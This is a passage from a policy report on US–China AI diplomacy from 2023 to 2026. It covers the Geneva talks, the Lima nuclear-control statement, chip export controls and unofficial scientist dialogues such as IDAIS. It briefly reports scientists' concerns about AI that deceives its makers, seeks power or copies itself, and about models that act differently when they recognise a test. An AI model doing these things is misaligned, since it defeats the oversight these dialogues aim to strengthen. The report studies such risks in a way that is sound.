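Scott Singer, who organises unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts, gives a similar account but assigns less blame. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans had prepared for a detailed discussion of extreme risks, while the Chinese had come to get export controls lifted. His account fits the documents better than McGuire's, because the two summaries of the Woodside summit already show this mismatch in expectations.

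Sullivan has given two explanations of his own. In the better known one, he told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally" view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Few officials of his rank have come so close to the critics' claim that the Chinese government sees safety proposals as attempts at containment. But he was talking about American proposals for limits in general, and he did not attribute the suspicion to the chip controls. McGuire links it to a distrust of arms control that is much older than the controls. Sullivan would also be unlikely to blame the controls, since he did more than almost anyone to bring them about.

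His view of such talks may have added to the suspicion. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, he described talks with China on AI risk as a modern version of arms control, in which each side builds up its capabilities while discussing limits. He listed the opening of the AI dialogue among the areas where Washington had kept cooperating with China while competing with it, and did not complain about how the dialogue had gone. He acknowledged that China protests about the controls "at great length" and calls them containment.

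Sullivan's other explanation is that Chinese officials were less convinced than people in Washington that artificial general intelligence was coming. Misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and loss of control therefore seemed abstract to them and largely irrelevant to how Chinese companies were using AI. Remler, who was at the talks, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and he doubts that China is as uninterested in general intelligence, or as unaware of its dangers, as it has claimed. If he is right, Chinese officials feigned some of their indifference at Geneva.

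Nearly all of this account comes from Americans, most of them former officials who had worked on the policy or analysts advising Trump on what to do next. Defenders of the chip controls have an interest in saying that Beijing came only to seek access to chips, rather than that the controls spoiled the meeting. Chinese officials have the opposite interest, but have published little about the meeting beyond their readout.

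The May 2024 Geopolitechs commentary is the best substitute for a Chinese participant's account. Its author, a former practitioner of international law, had recently joined several expert discussions on AI governance in China and abroad. The Americans there mostly wanted to know whether China took "existential risks" seriously, by which the author means the use of AI to make or control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI, including how far American export controls and sanctions would reach.

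The author also reports a Chinese complaint that hardly appears in the American accounts. Some Chinese experts believed their country was already ahead in regulating AI. Chinese companies had to meet legal requirements on training data, watermarks and safety evaluations, while the United States relied on voluntary promises from companies and an executive order that might not survive the next election. According to the commentary, the Chinese government and companies doubted that Washington could or would regulate its own industry.

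Keaten (2024) reported in *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* that the American delegation in Geneva planned to explain how it was managing risk through voluntary commitments from leading companies and required safety tests. The voluntary commitments would have weakened this presentation, because a Chinese regulator who held the views in Geopolitechs would have seen them as evidence of American weakness, even if the United States had lifted its chip controls.

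### Whether China offered safety for chips

Singer argues that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal in 2026, "just as it was rejected in 2024". This suggests that someone proposed such a deal in 2024, but he does not say who, or what China would have promised.

The other accounts describe less than an offer. The Chinese ministry recorded a protest, McGuire recalls complaints, and The Economist's sources describe a precondition that Washington lift the controls before the discussion could start. For a trade, Beijing would also have had to offer a commitment of its own, such as testing before release whether models could help someone make biological weapons, and none of the published accounts mentions one.

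Most likely, the Chinese delegates asked for relief from the export controls and the Americans repeated that the controls were not negotiable. Singer could fairly call that a rejection. But it doesn't show that Washington turned down a detailed safety agreement to protect the controls, or that Beijing had one to offer.

The Geneva talks are a poor test of exchange leverage. Beijing clearly wanted the chips, but Washington had announced four days earlier that it would not bargain over them, so China had no reason to reveal what it would concede for them. Lead leverage had no visible effect. The United States was ahead in 2024, yet no account reports that the Chinese delegation showed interest in mutual limits. McGuire would answer that the lead was too small.

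### Why risk got so little attention

Discussion of the export controls took up time that the delegations could have spent on AI risk. The Chinese readout and the American recollections agree that the Chinese side raised the controls, but nobody has said how many of the seven hours this took. It is less clear whether the Chinese side protested because it distrusted American motives or because it wanted to buy chips. Sullivan's remark about a trap suggests distrust, while McGuire and Singer describe something more like bargaining. The delegation could easily have had both motives.

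China also has a history of using one dispute to put pressure on another. Isaac Kardon wrote after Woodside that Beijing had long suspended military contacts to show displeasure over other matters, then offered to resume them as a concession. As another example, American diplomats told The Economist that China ended climate discussions in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. So Beijing might have brought some other grievance to Geneva even without the chip controls. But chips are far more relevant to AI than Taiwan is to the climate, so a complaint about them was bound to take up more of the meeting than an unrelated one.

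The choice of delegates probably made little difference by itself. Beijing may have picked its North America department because it wanted to raise the export controls, in which case the delegation was a result of the dispute, or because nobody had settled which agency was in charge of AI, in which case the controls had nothing to do with the choice. Either way, officials from the technology ministries were present and could have discussed risk if instructed to.

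Chinese doubts about extreme risks are a better rival explanation. They would have cut short any discussion of runaway AI even without US chip controls. Later events support this. Singer writes that by 2026 China had begun to invest more in AI safety, and the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's. Singer concludes that the Americans are no longer alone in taking such dangers seriously. The main chip controls were in force throughout this period, so they did not stop Chinese researchers from coming to share the concern.

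No participant has said that the accusation of misuse derailed the talks, and Geopolitechs treats it as one of two points of friction in a generally civil meeting. But it was the clearest case of security framing at Geneva, because it made China's use of AI one of the dangers under discussion. The accusation came from national security officials who were worried about Chinese military power and had said in advance that they would make it. It probably made a Chinese counter-complaint more likely.

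These obstacles limited the discussion but did not block an agreement, because neither side is known to have proposed one. After Woodside, Sheehan had advised the two countries to begin by learning how the other regulates AI, and the readouts suggest that the delegations did a little of this. Geneva gives only slight support to the claim that the talks would have achieved more without the security framing. Without the quarrel over chips, the officials might have had a longer and friendlier conversation about risk, and perhaps set a date for the next one.

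None of the accounts by McGuire, Sullivan, Remler and Singer, the readouts, or the Geopolitechs commentary mentions AI safety advocates or their rhetoric as a reason for the poor results. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes the broader accusation that talk of an AI race with China is undermining international cooperation. It criticizes, among others, people who want government contracts or looser regulation, a description that does not fit most safety advocates well.

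The advocates' influence is easier to see in the Americans' wish to discuss runaway AI, which safety researchers had worried about long before any government put it on a diplomatic agenda. The Chinese delegates reportedly dismissed the subject as academic. If the advocates contributed to the failure at Geneva, they probably did so by persuading Washington of a danger that Beijing did not yet believe in, rather than by turning Beijing against the talks through their support for the chip controls.

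## The November 2024 nuclear statement and the missing second round

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal AI talks for more than two years, but they did reach one agreement. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The chip controls were in force at the time, so they did not rule out every agreement on AI. But this agreement didn't require either country to hold back its AI development, so it is weak evidence about whether the two could reach harder ones. The dates suggest that the American election and the Trump administration's lack of interest explain the missing second round better than any new chip rule does.

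### What the Lima statement says

The two leaders signed no joint document, but each government published its own readout. The White House readout (2024) and *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, both contain the phrase "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither sentence mentions AI, though each comes at or near the end of a passage about it. Xinhua's short report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), made the meaning explicit by adding "instead of AI".

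The American readout also says the leaders affirmed the need to address AI's risks and improve its safety, and stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese ministry's text omits all of this and mentions only international cooperation and "AI for good for all". Han and Yang's Chinese-language report for Xinhua also leaves out the military sentence, so the omission doesn't come from translation. The Chinese account of the Woodside summit had likewise left out risk and safety.

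The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still help detect a missile launch or draw up a leader's options. A president who ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have made the decision. Neither government defined human control or offered a way to check the other's compliance.

Later descriptions sometimes overstate the statement's scope. The retired American general Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites it as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch, but the text doesn't mention execution. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts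 are cautiously optimistic*. He would prefer the two governments to agree on red lines and detailed methods for assessing the risks, and to bring in the other nuclear powers.

### Why one sentence took more than a year

In June 2023 Sullivan announced the goal of a global accord under which AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision, the Deccan Herald reported. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said Washington had already made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control and would welcome the same from China and Russia, according to Asia Financial.

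Beijing was wary of similar texts and, as China-US Focus noted, had declined to sign an American-drafted declaration on the responsible military use of AI. A reporter in Lima told Sullivan that China had also refused a few months earlier to join a text on AI and nuclear launches from a meeting in Seoul (White House, 2024). Asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did.

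Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the November 2024 nuclear statement took more than a year to negotiate. Without mentioning chips, he gave two reasons for expecting difficulty. Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow.

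If he is right about how long the negotiation took, it was under way by November 2023, around the time the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls and six months before the Geneva meeting. The newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting with producing the statement. The meeting may have helped, but on that timeline the idea came before it.

Sullivan worried in 2024 that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on almost anything about either technology. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. "You need to start somewhere," he told reporters in Lima. He valued the statement mainly as a precedent, calling it "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI" in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. He was judging his own work, however,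 and no further agreement on AI followed while he was in office.

### How much the statement counts against the charge

Xi complained about the chip controls at the same meeting. In his opening remarks, he said that "small yard, high fences" was no way for a major country to behave (KNPR, 2024). The phrase is Sullivan's description of his own policy of strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. According to the Chinese readout, Xi also warned against depriving another country of its right to development to stay ahead, and against using national security as a pretext for containment. Biden defended the controls again.

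Yet Xi also listed AI alongside climate change as a global challenge on which the two countries should cooperate, and he accepted a proposal that Washington had been promoting for well over a year. So Beijing could regard the controls as containment and still agree to an American proposal about AI risk. The Lima agreement is evidence against the claim that the controls made such agreements impossible.

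A more careful critic can answer that Lima was an easy case. McGuire, who defends the controls, supplies the best argument for this. He calls the statement sensible but thinks it is no model for harder agreements, which would probably constrain China's development of AI. Even among military uses, he considers nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because he can think of no other capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. (The wider agreement on military decisions that Bessent later reported would count against this, if Beijing confirmed it.)

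Washington gave up even less by making the statement, since the United States had already adopted the policy. Because the statement slowed down neither country, it is weak evidence of how Beijing would have responded to a proposal such as a limit on training large models.

The length of the negotiation gives the critics some support. If such an undemanding sentence took more than a year to agree on, Chinese officials must have been either very suspicious of American proposals or in no hurry, and the export controls may have been one reason for the suspicion. But Beijing distrusted arms control before the export controls existed, and Russia's objections would have been a problem even without them.

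### What the governments said about a second round

Both governments said in August 2024 that they wanted to meet again. After Sullivan's talks with Wang Yi in Beijing, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that the two had agreed to a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The next day Sullivan told the press that they had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" (White House transcript, 2024).

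They agreed to this during a visit in which they also argued about chips. Wang urged Washington to stop suppressing China's technology, and Sullivan described a "vigorous give-and-take" about the controls and said they still disagreed. Neither man publicly made the next AI meeting conditional on the outcome.

"At an appropriate time" is vague enough that diplomats can use it to put something off indefinitely. The Chinese sentence containing that phrase also promised a video call between military commanders. In its readout of the Lima summit, the White House welcomed renewed contact between commanders, but neither its readout nor China's mentioned a second round of AI talks. VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, said it was unclear whether the nuclear statement would lead to any such talks. Sullivan admitted that Trump's team had not assured him it would carry the agreement forward.

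### The suspension over Taiwan

China had broken off related talks on arms control that summer. On 17 July 2024, its Foreign Ministry said it would hold off on a new round of consultations, last held in November 2023, because of American weapons sales to Taiwan (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). In June 2024 alone, Washington had approved $300 million in aircraft parts for Taiwan and $360 million in drones and similar weapons. The State Department replied that Beijing's decision increased the risk of an arms race.

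Arms sales to Taiwan may not have been the only reason Beijing halted the talks. In January, a White House official was already urging Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing nuclear risk, according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). Liang lists only one sale to Taiwan between the November consultations and that appeal, a $300 million package of military electronics. Beijing therefore seems to have been slow to engage before most of the sales.

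The suspension does not explain the missing AI talks very well. China agreed to a second round only six weeks after the suspension. Four months after the suspension, it accepted a statement about nuclear weapons, the subject of the suspended consultations. Beijing was evidently treating AI separately, or had at least left itself room to do so.

The episode also shows that Beijing can openly suspend a dialogue to punish Washington. A spokesman announced the suspension and gave the reason. Beijing appears to have made no similar announcement citing the chip controls, so it is less likely that the controls led Beijing to cancel the second round outright. It could still have put off scheduling the round.

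### The election and the December controls

The American election, ten weeks after Sullivan's visit to Beijing, fits the dates better. A Chinese official deciding in September or October whether to prepare for another round could not have known who would be president by the third round. Sullivan said in August that the Chinese side saw elections and transitions as sensitive periods, although he added that they had not specifically discussed this election.

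Beijing completed the nuclear statement with Biden after Trump had won, so it was still willing to deal with the outgoing administration. But the statement needed no further meetings, whereas a series of talks would have depended on Trump's officials. According to Sullivan, Chinese leaders also felt less urgency about AI risk than the Americans did.

Washington announced new chip controls on 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima summit. It added 140 companies to the Entity List, 136 of them Chinese, according to Caixin Global (2024). It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough for them to train and run large models. The new rules reached further abroad too, covering some foreign products made with even small amounts of American know-how, according to Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs*.

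Beijing retaliated against the US trade restriction within a day by imposing its own. China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened checks on graphite. Fortune (2024) noted that these materials have potential military uses. There is no sign that Beijing also called off an AI meeting.

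The December controls came too late to explain why the governments had not met in the three months after Sullivan's visit. At most, they could have prevented a meeting in the seven weeks before Trump took office. The AI Diffusion Framework came a week before Biden left office and could hardly have affected any talks under him.

The controls could still have damaged trust. Xi had said in Lima that an America that "always says one thing but does another" would undermine it, and sixteen days later Washington issued controls he could cite as an example. Chinese officials may also have expected more controls all autumn, since Washington had tightened them the year before and was still defending them in August. That expectation could have made Beijing reluctant to set a date for a second round. The timeline doesn't show whether the delay came from this reluctance, from waiting for the election,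 or from a lack of urgency, because neither government has published a proposed date or a refusal.

### Washington's lack of interest after January 2025

From January 2025, the better explanation for the missing second round is the change of administration in Washington. Sullivan says he told the incoming team to "pick up that dialogue", but that they took a more laissez-faire view of AI and did not seem very interested. He is a political opponent of that administration, but other evidence supports him. In April 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the US government's Sandia laboratories, noted that the new administration had not said whether it would continue the talks. By then, Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety and made American dominance in AI the aim of policy.

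People on the Chinese side seem to have been more willing to talk. McGuire, who is deeply suspicious of Beijing's motives, writes that the Chinese government had "long sought such a dialogue". AI Safety in China reports that Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, publicly called in January 2026 for the official talks to resume. He did not speak for his government, but his appeal is hard to reconcile with the idea that resentment over chips had made the subject unwelcome in Beijing.

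Rivalry with China may have done some of the damage in Washington instead. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they saw a race that only one country could win and wanted to speed up. His account supports the critics' broader complaint about treating AI as a contest between nations. It is weaker evidence against AI safety advocates because, according to the same article, the people in the industry who most feared superintelligence were telling the administration that talks with China were essential.

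Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Washington's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and that the two sides held an AI dialogue that September. The main chip controls were still in force, so a change of mind in Washington was enough to restart the talks.

It is harder to say how Beijing would have responded if Washington had proposed a meeting in early 2025, when the December and January controls were new. It might have refused, or come mainly to protest, as it had in Geneva. The new administration showed so little interest in a meeting that Beijing never had to decide whether to attend.

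## Scientist dialogues and unofficial talks, 2023 to 2026

Chinese and Western experts kept meeting during the two years when their governments held no formal AI talks. The IDAIS scientists have met five times since October 2023, and two older American–Chinese dialogues also continued. The chip controls did not end any of these dialogues, but Washington made cooperation harder for some Chinese participants, especially by adding the AI company Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of AI to the Entity List in early 2025. There is much less evidence that the experts changed what either government did.

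### The IDAIS meetings

Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The safety research organisation FAR.AI ran the event with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's account, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Bengio and Russell are among the best-known people warning of severe harm from AI, so AI safety advocates helped create this channel between Chinese and Western scientists. They did so in the same month that the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls.

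The Ditchley signatories asked for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, to keep uncontrolled AI development from posing unacceptable risks. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists twenty signatories, four of them based in China at the time.

The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI as partner host (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). This time 13 of the 25 listed signatories were based in China, including former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Zhipu chief executive Zhang Peng, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, also signed.

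The Beijing statement was more specific than the first. The scientists wanted to prohibit AI systems that could copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power or deceive their makers, as well as systems that would help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Their model was the Cold War, when scientific and governmental coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. On the second day they presented these red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to the organisers.

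In Venice that September, IDAIS asked governments to treat AI safety as a global public good and set it apart as an area for cooperation. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* was thus close to the opposite of a security framing. The signatories wanted international agreements on how to handle AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research into ways for outsiders to check those guarantees.

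Twelve of the 33 people listed as signing in Venice were based in China, including Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, also signed. Later that year, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay in which he proposed denying chips to the democracies' adversaries. Evidently, an AI company's staff can work with Chinese scientists on safety while its leadership argues for keeping chips from China.

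The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was the first since a series of new American restrictions began in December 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute were the local partners. Hinton, Yao, Russell and Fu Ying attended, along with the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen. The participants discussed deception by AI systems, and their statement gave examples of models that had undermined their makers' attempts to control them. The scientists asked governments to require safety testing before and after a model's release, and to agree on red lines that an international body could verify. They again met senior Chinese officials afterwards. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter about that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, counted the statement among the main developments.

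The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell signed its statement, as they had at Ditchley, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The statement focused on criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. The scientists expected even those with few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

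Their main request was for states to recognise this common threat and commit to preventing it. The full text, published by Tsinghua University (2026), assigns a particular responsibility to the United States and China. The more detailed proposals would restrain developers:

- Governments and companies would agree on levels of cyberattack ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, with legal force behind them.
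- Developers would let trusted defenders use a powerful model first, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.
- Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would work on filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data.
- Governments would coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

The text does not mention chips or export controls. Loss of control, which had dominated the Beijing and Shanghai statements, appears mainly as a warning about the future. One reason may be that the two governments can agree more easily about terrorists than about limits on their own models. But Anthropic's announcement of its flaw-finding Mythos model that month was probably reason enough.

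The longer gaps between later IDAIS meetings are one small sign of strain. The first three meetings were five or six months apart, but the gaps before the Shanghai and London meetings were ten and nine months. The organisers do not attribute the longer gaps to American policy in any of their summaries. The series had also grown by then, and larger meetings take longer to arrange.

### Three other dialogues

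The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since about 2019, before the chip controls. Its participants have published little about individual sessions. In mid-2026 two of them, R. David Edelman of Brookings and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, jointly described the work at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, said progress over the seven years had been "very jagged". He said some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then one would make considerable progress.

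A separate group of former officials and experts met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes the group's work since around 2018, much of which concerned military accidents. In one exercise, an autonomous weapon from one imaginary country killed a pilot from another because its algorithm malfunctioned. The participants soon realized that nobody would believe it was an accident if it happened between rivals as tense as the United States and China.

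According to a former senior American official in the group, the exercise persuaded the Chinese participants to move beyond general principles. By 2024 the two sides were drafting standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. They planned to turn next to the use of AI in making chemical and biological weapons.

These discussions could be unpleasant. The same official recalled a Chinese participant suggesting that a weapon that was 75 percent safe would be good enough, then asking whether the harm amounted to "one dead American". The participant may have been joking. Shanahan, the retired general, said the two sides had misunderstood each other about what counted as an autonomous weapon until they wrote down their definitions.

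The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a broader dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth round took place in Beijing in October 2025, a year after the seventh. The delegates discussed chips at length, unlike the scientists in London. They proposed that both governments replace broad restrictions on advanced chips with permits for uses unrelated to national security.

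In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), participants also agreed that the two governments should begin official talks on AI safety and make their testing methods compatible. They recommended that leading AI companies and safety experts hold a separate dialogue on loss of control, protected from the ups and downs of the wider relationship. They also agreed that neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres.

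The delegates were not a neutral sample of opinion, since they included Triolo on the American side and the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association on the Chinese side. Their agreement shows that people who disliked the restrictions could complain about them and also make detailed proposals on safety.

The delegates also found that the Chinese term *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", did not match American usage well. A Chinese expert who talks about AI *anquan* may therefore mean accidents, crime and threats to the state all at once, without adopting anything like the American security framing.

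### The meetings and the restrictions side by side

| Period | American restrictions | Meetings of experts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chip controls tightened | IDAIS at Ditchley Park |
| March to October 2024 | No new round on the same scale | IDAIS in Beijing and Venice; military AI dialogue in Thailand; National Committee's seventh round |
| December 2024 to April 2025 | 140 companies listed and memory chips restricted; AI Diffusion Framework issued; Zhipu listed; Beijing Academy of AI listed; H20 exports banned | First scientific exchange on AI safety in Singapore |
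| May to December 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework withdrawn | IDAIS in Shanghai; National Committee's eighth round in Beijing |
| January to July 2026 | Limited H200 exports approved | IDAIS in London; second scientific exchange in Singapore; Brookings and Tsinghua participants at the UN in Geneva |

Chinese institutions hosted two major meetings in the second half of 2025, which suggests that tighter controls did not quickly drive Chinese experts away. The table doesn't show whether people spoke less openly than before, or whether some who would have come stayed at home.

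### Why the talks continued

Edelman gave the clearest explanation in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast he recorded with Hass at the UN conference. He said the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue took place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". In his view, the two governments distrust each other on AI, but both fear that it could start an unintended war and that non-state actors could use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He compared this to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow could sometimes discuss their most serious security interests despite their hostility.

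If the talks never depended on trust, policies that destroy trust need not destroy the talks, which complicates the charge against the security framing. Edelman's dialogue is explicitly about national security, which suggests that security can also be a reason to meet. Critics object to the version of the framing that treats China itself as part of the danger, which leaves much less room for a shared interest.

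Unofficial talks also carry little political risk for governments. Edelman noted that participants can explore ideas while both governments keep "total deniability". A Chinese official who resents the chip controls therefore has little reason to stop a Tsinghua professor from attending, particularly if the professor comes back with useful information. Americans in the Thailand group assumed somebody at every meeting was there to collect intelligence on them. The former official did not mind, because he wanted his ideas to reach the Chinese government.

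The National Committee's delegates thought bad official relations had made their work more important. They described unofficial talks as often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange" on these subjects. Organisers of such talks naturally think they are valuable, but by October 2025 the official AI talks had been dormant for well over a year.

### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of AI

US security policy affected the dialogues most directly through the Entity List. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to it. Two of Zhipu's leaders had signed IDAIS statements. Zhipu had also signed voluntary safety commitments for AI companies at a summit in Seoul eight months before the listing, although the Chinese government did not join the statement other governments issued there.

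The only explanation in the Federal Register rule (2025) is one sentence stating that the companies' AI research advanced China's military modernisation. The rule gives no public evidence for this and does not mention the safety commitments. By default, officials will refuse licences to send the companies American goods, software or technology covered by the export rules.

The Beijing Academy of AI followed in March, a year after co-hosting the IDAIS meeting. It was one of 80 organisations from several countries whose listing the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). In its Federal Register notice (2025), BIS accused the academy of trying to acquire American items to support military modernisation. It also said that the academy and another listed organisation had developed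 large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

The academy called itself a private non-profit research institution and said the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It also cited its participation in international dialogues on AI safety, Cheng (2025) reported in China Daily's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*. Zhipu had rejected its own listing in similar terms, but said in a statement translated by Geopolitechs that the listing would not materially affect its business and that it would keep taking part in global AI.

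MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) forecast wider damage. The safety dialogues have shown little public sign of it so far. No one has reported that Zhipu withdrew its Seoul commitments or that IDAIS excluded either organisation. The academy did not co-host the Shanghai meeting, but IDAIS had found a local partner there, so the academy's absence as co-host is not evidence either way about the listing's effect.

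The listings are more likely to hinder close technical work than looser forms of contact. They do not stop anyone from attending a conference or signing a statement, and published research generally falls outside the export rules. But an American company that wanted to show Zhipu its unpublished methods for testing a dangerous model, for example, might need a licence that officials would refuse by default, and many lawyers would advise the company not to try. Sheehan recommended this kind of exchange in October 2026, when he suggested comparing ways to assess loss-of-control risk and to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test.

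The listings may also have discouraged others. A Chinese company that saw what happened to Zhipu could conclude that signing safety commitments earns no goodwill in Washington. Defenders of the listings can fairly reply that a safety pledge should not protect a company that helps the Chinese military, since otherwise any such company could sign one for cover. The US government has not published the evidence needed to judge whether that reply applies to Zhipu or the academy.

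### Visas, travel and membership

American visa policy affected people more directly than the Entity List did. The National Committee's delegates, including the Americans, asked Washington to make it easier for Chinese scholars of AI and semiconductors to get conference visas and to avoid "unjustified visa denials". They gave no figures, but they thought the denials were serious enough that basic research exchanges needed to be restored.

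Beijing also imposed limits, advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025. Chinese authorities reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive to gain bargaining power. The advice therefore looks more like a response to the wider technology rivalry than to anything AI safety advocates had said.

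The advice would have had little effect on IDAIS, which has met in Britain, China and Italy but never in the United States. Yao and Zhang both travelled to London in 2026. The advice could matter more for a young Chinese researcher who hoped to spend a few months at an American laboratory, or for smaller meetings at American universities, which are less publicly documented.

China was also not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States launched in November 2024. The network lets government testers compare their methods. China was absent partly because it had no national counterpart at the time, and partly because Washington had chosen to start with allies and partners. Chinese experts have since set up an institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) thought that how the institute handled domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension would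 shape discussion of frontier AI risks in China and abroad.

Other scientific bodies did include China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio, had an advisory panel whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The panel gave only technical advice and endorsed no policy. Still, China could easily have declined to nominate anyone, so its participation suggests that its government did not regard all Western work on AI safety as a plot to contain it.

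### Where the two countries' documents overlap

Chinese and American documents might show common ground even when officials fail to find it in meetings. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read laws, standards, official policies and company papers in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own people.

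The researchers labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them then independently rated how far the countries agreed on each topic, and settled any disagreements by discussion. They rated the overlap strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if the two sides mostly diverged.

The researchers found strong overlap between the US and China on the need for AI systems to be reliable and for users to know how they work. Both countries also wanted to use AI to improve safety, such as by finding weaknesses in software, and to consult companies and outside experts. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, model testing and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy, legal liability and several other methods of governance.

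The details on dangerous capabilities are the most useful for understanding the talks. A draft Chinese standard mentioned that AI could be used to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped this. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classed the topic as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents addressed how much a model would actually help someone build a weapon. The researchers found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades human control, but far more discussion of it in the American documents.

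The documents were collected in April 2024, a month before the official talks in Geneva. The findings therefore support the view that the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the danger, regardless of their views on chips. The findings also suggest that reliability or software security would have been easier topics to start with than runaway AI.

The study has some weaknesses as a guide to later talks. The researchers did not measure how consistently different people would sort the passages. Much of the American material came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, so he has a stake in finding subjects worth discussing. The study also can't measure the effect of the chip controls, because it has no comparable set of documents from before October 2022.

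### The Singapore exchange of 2026

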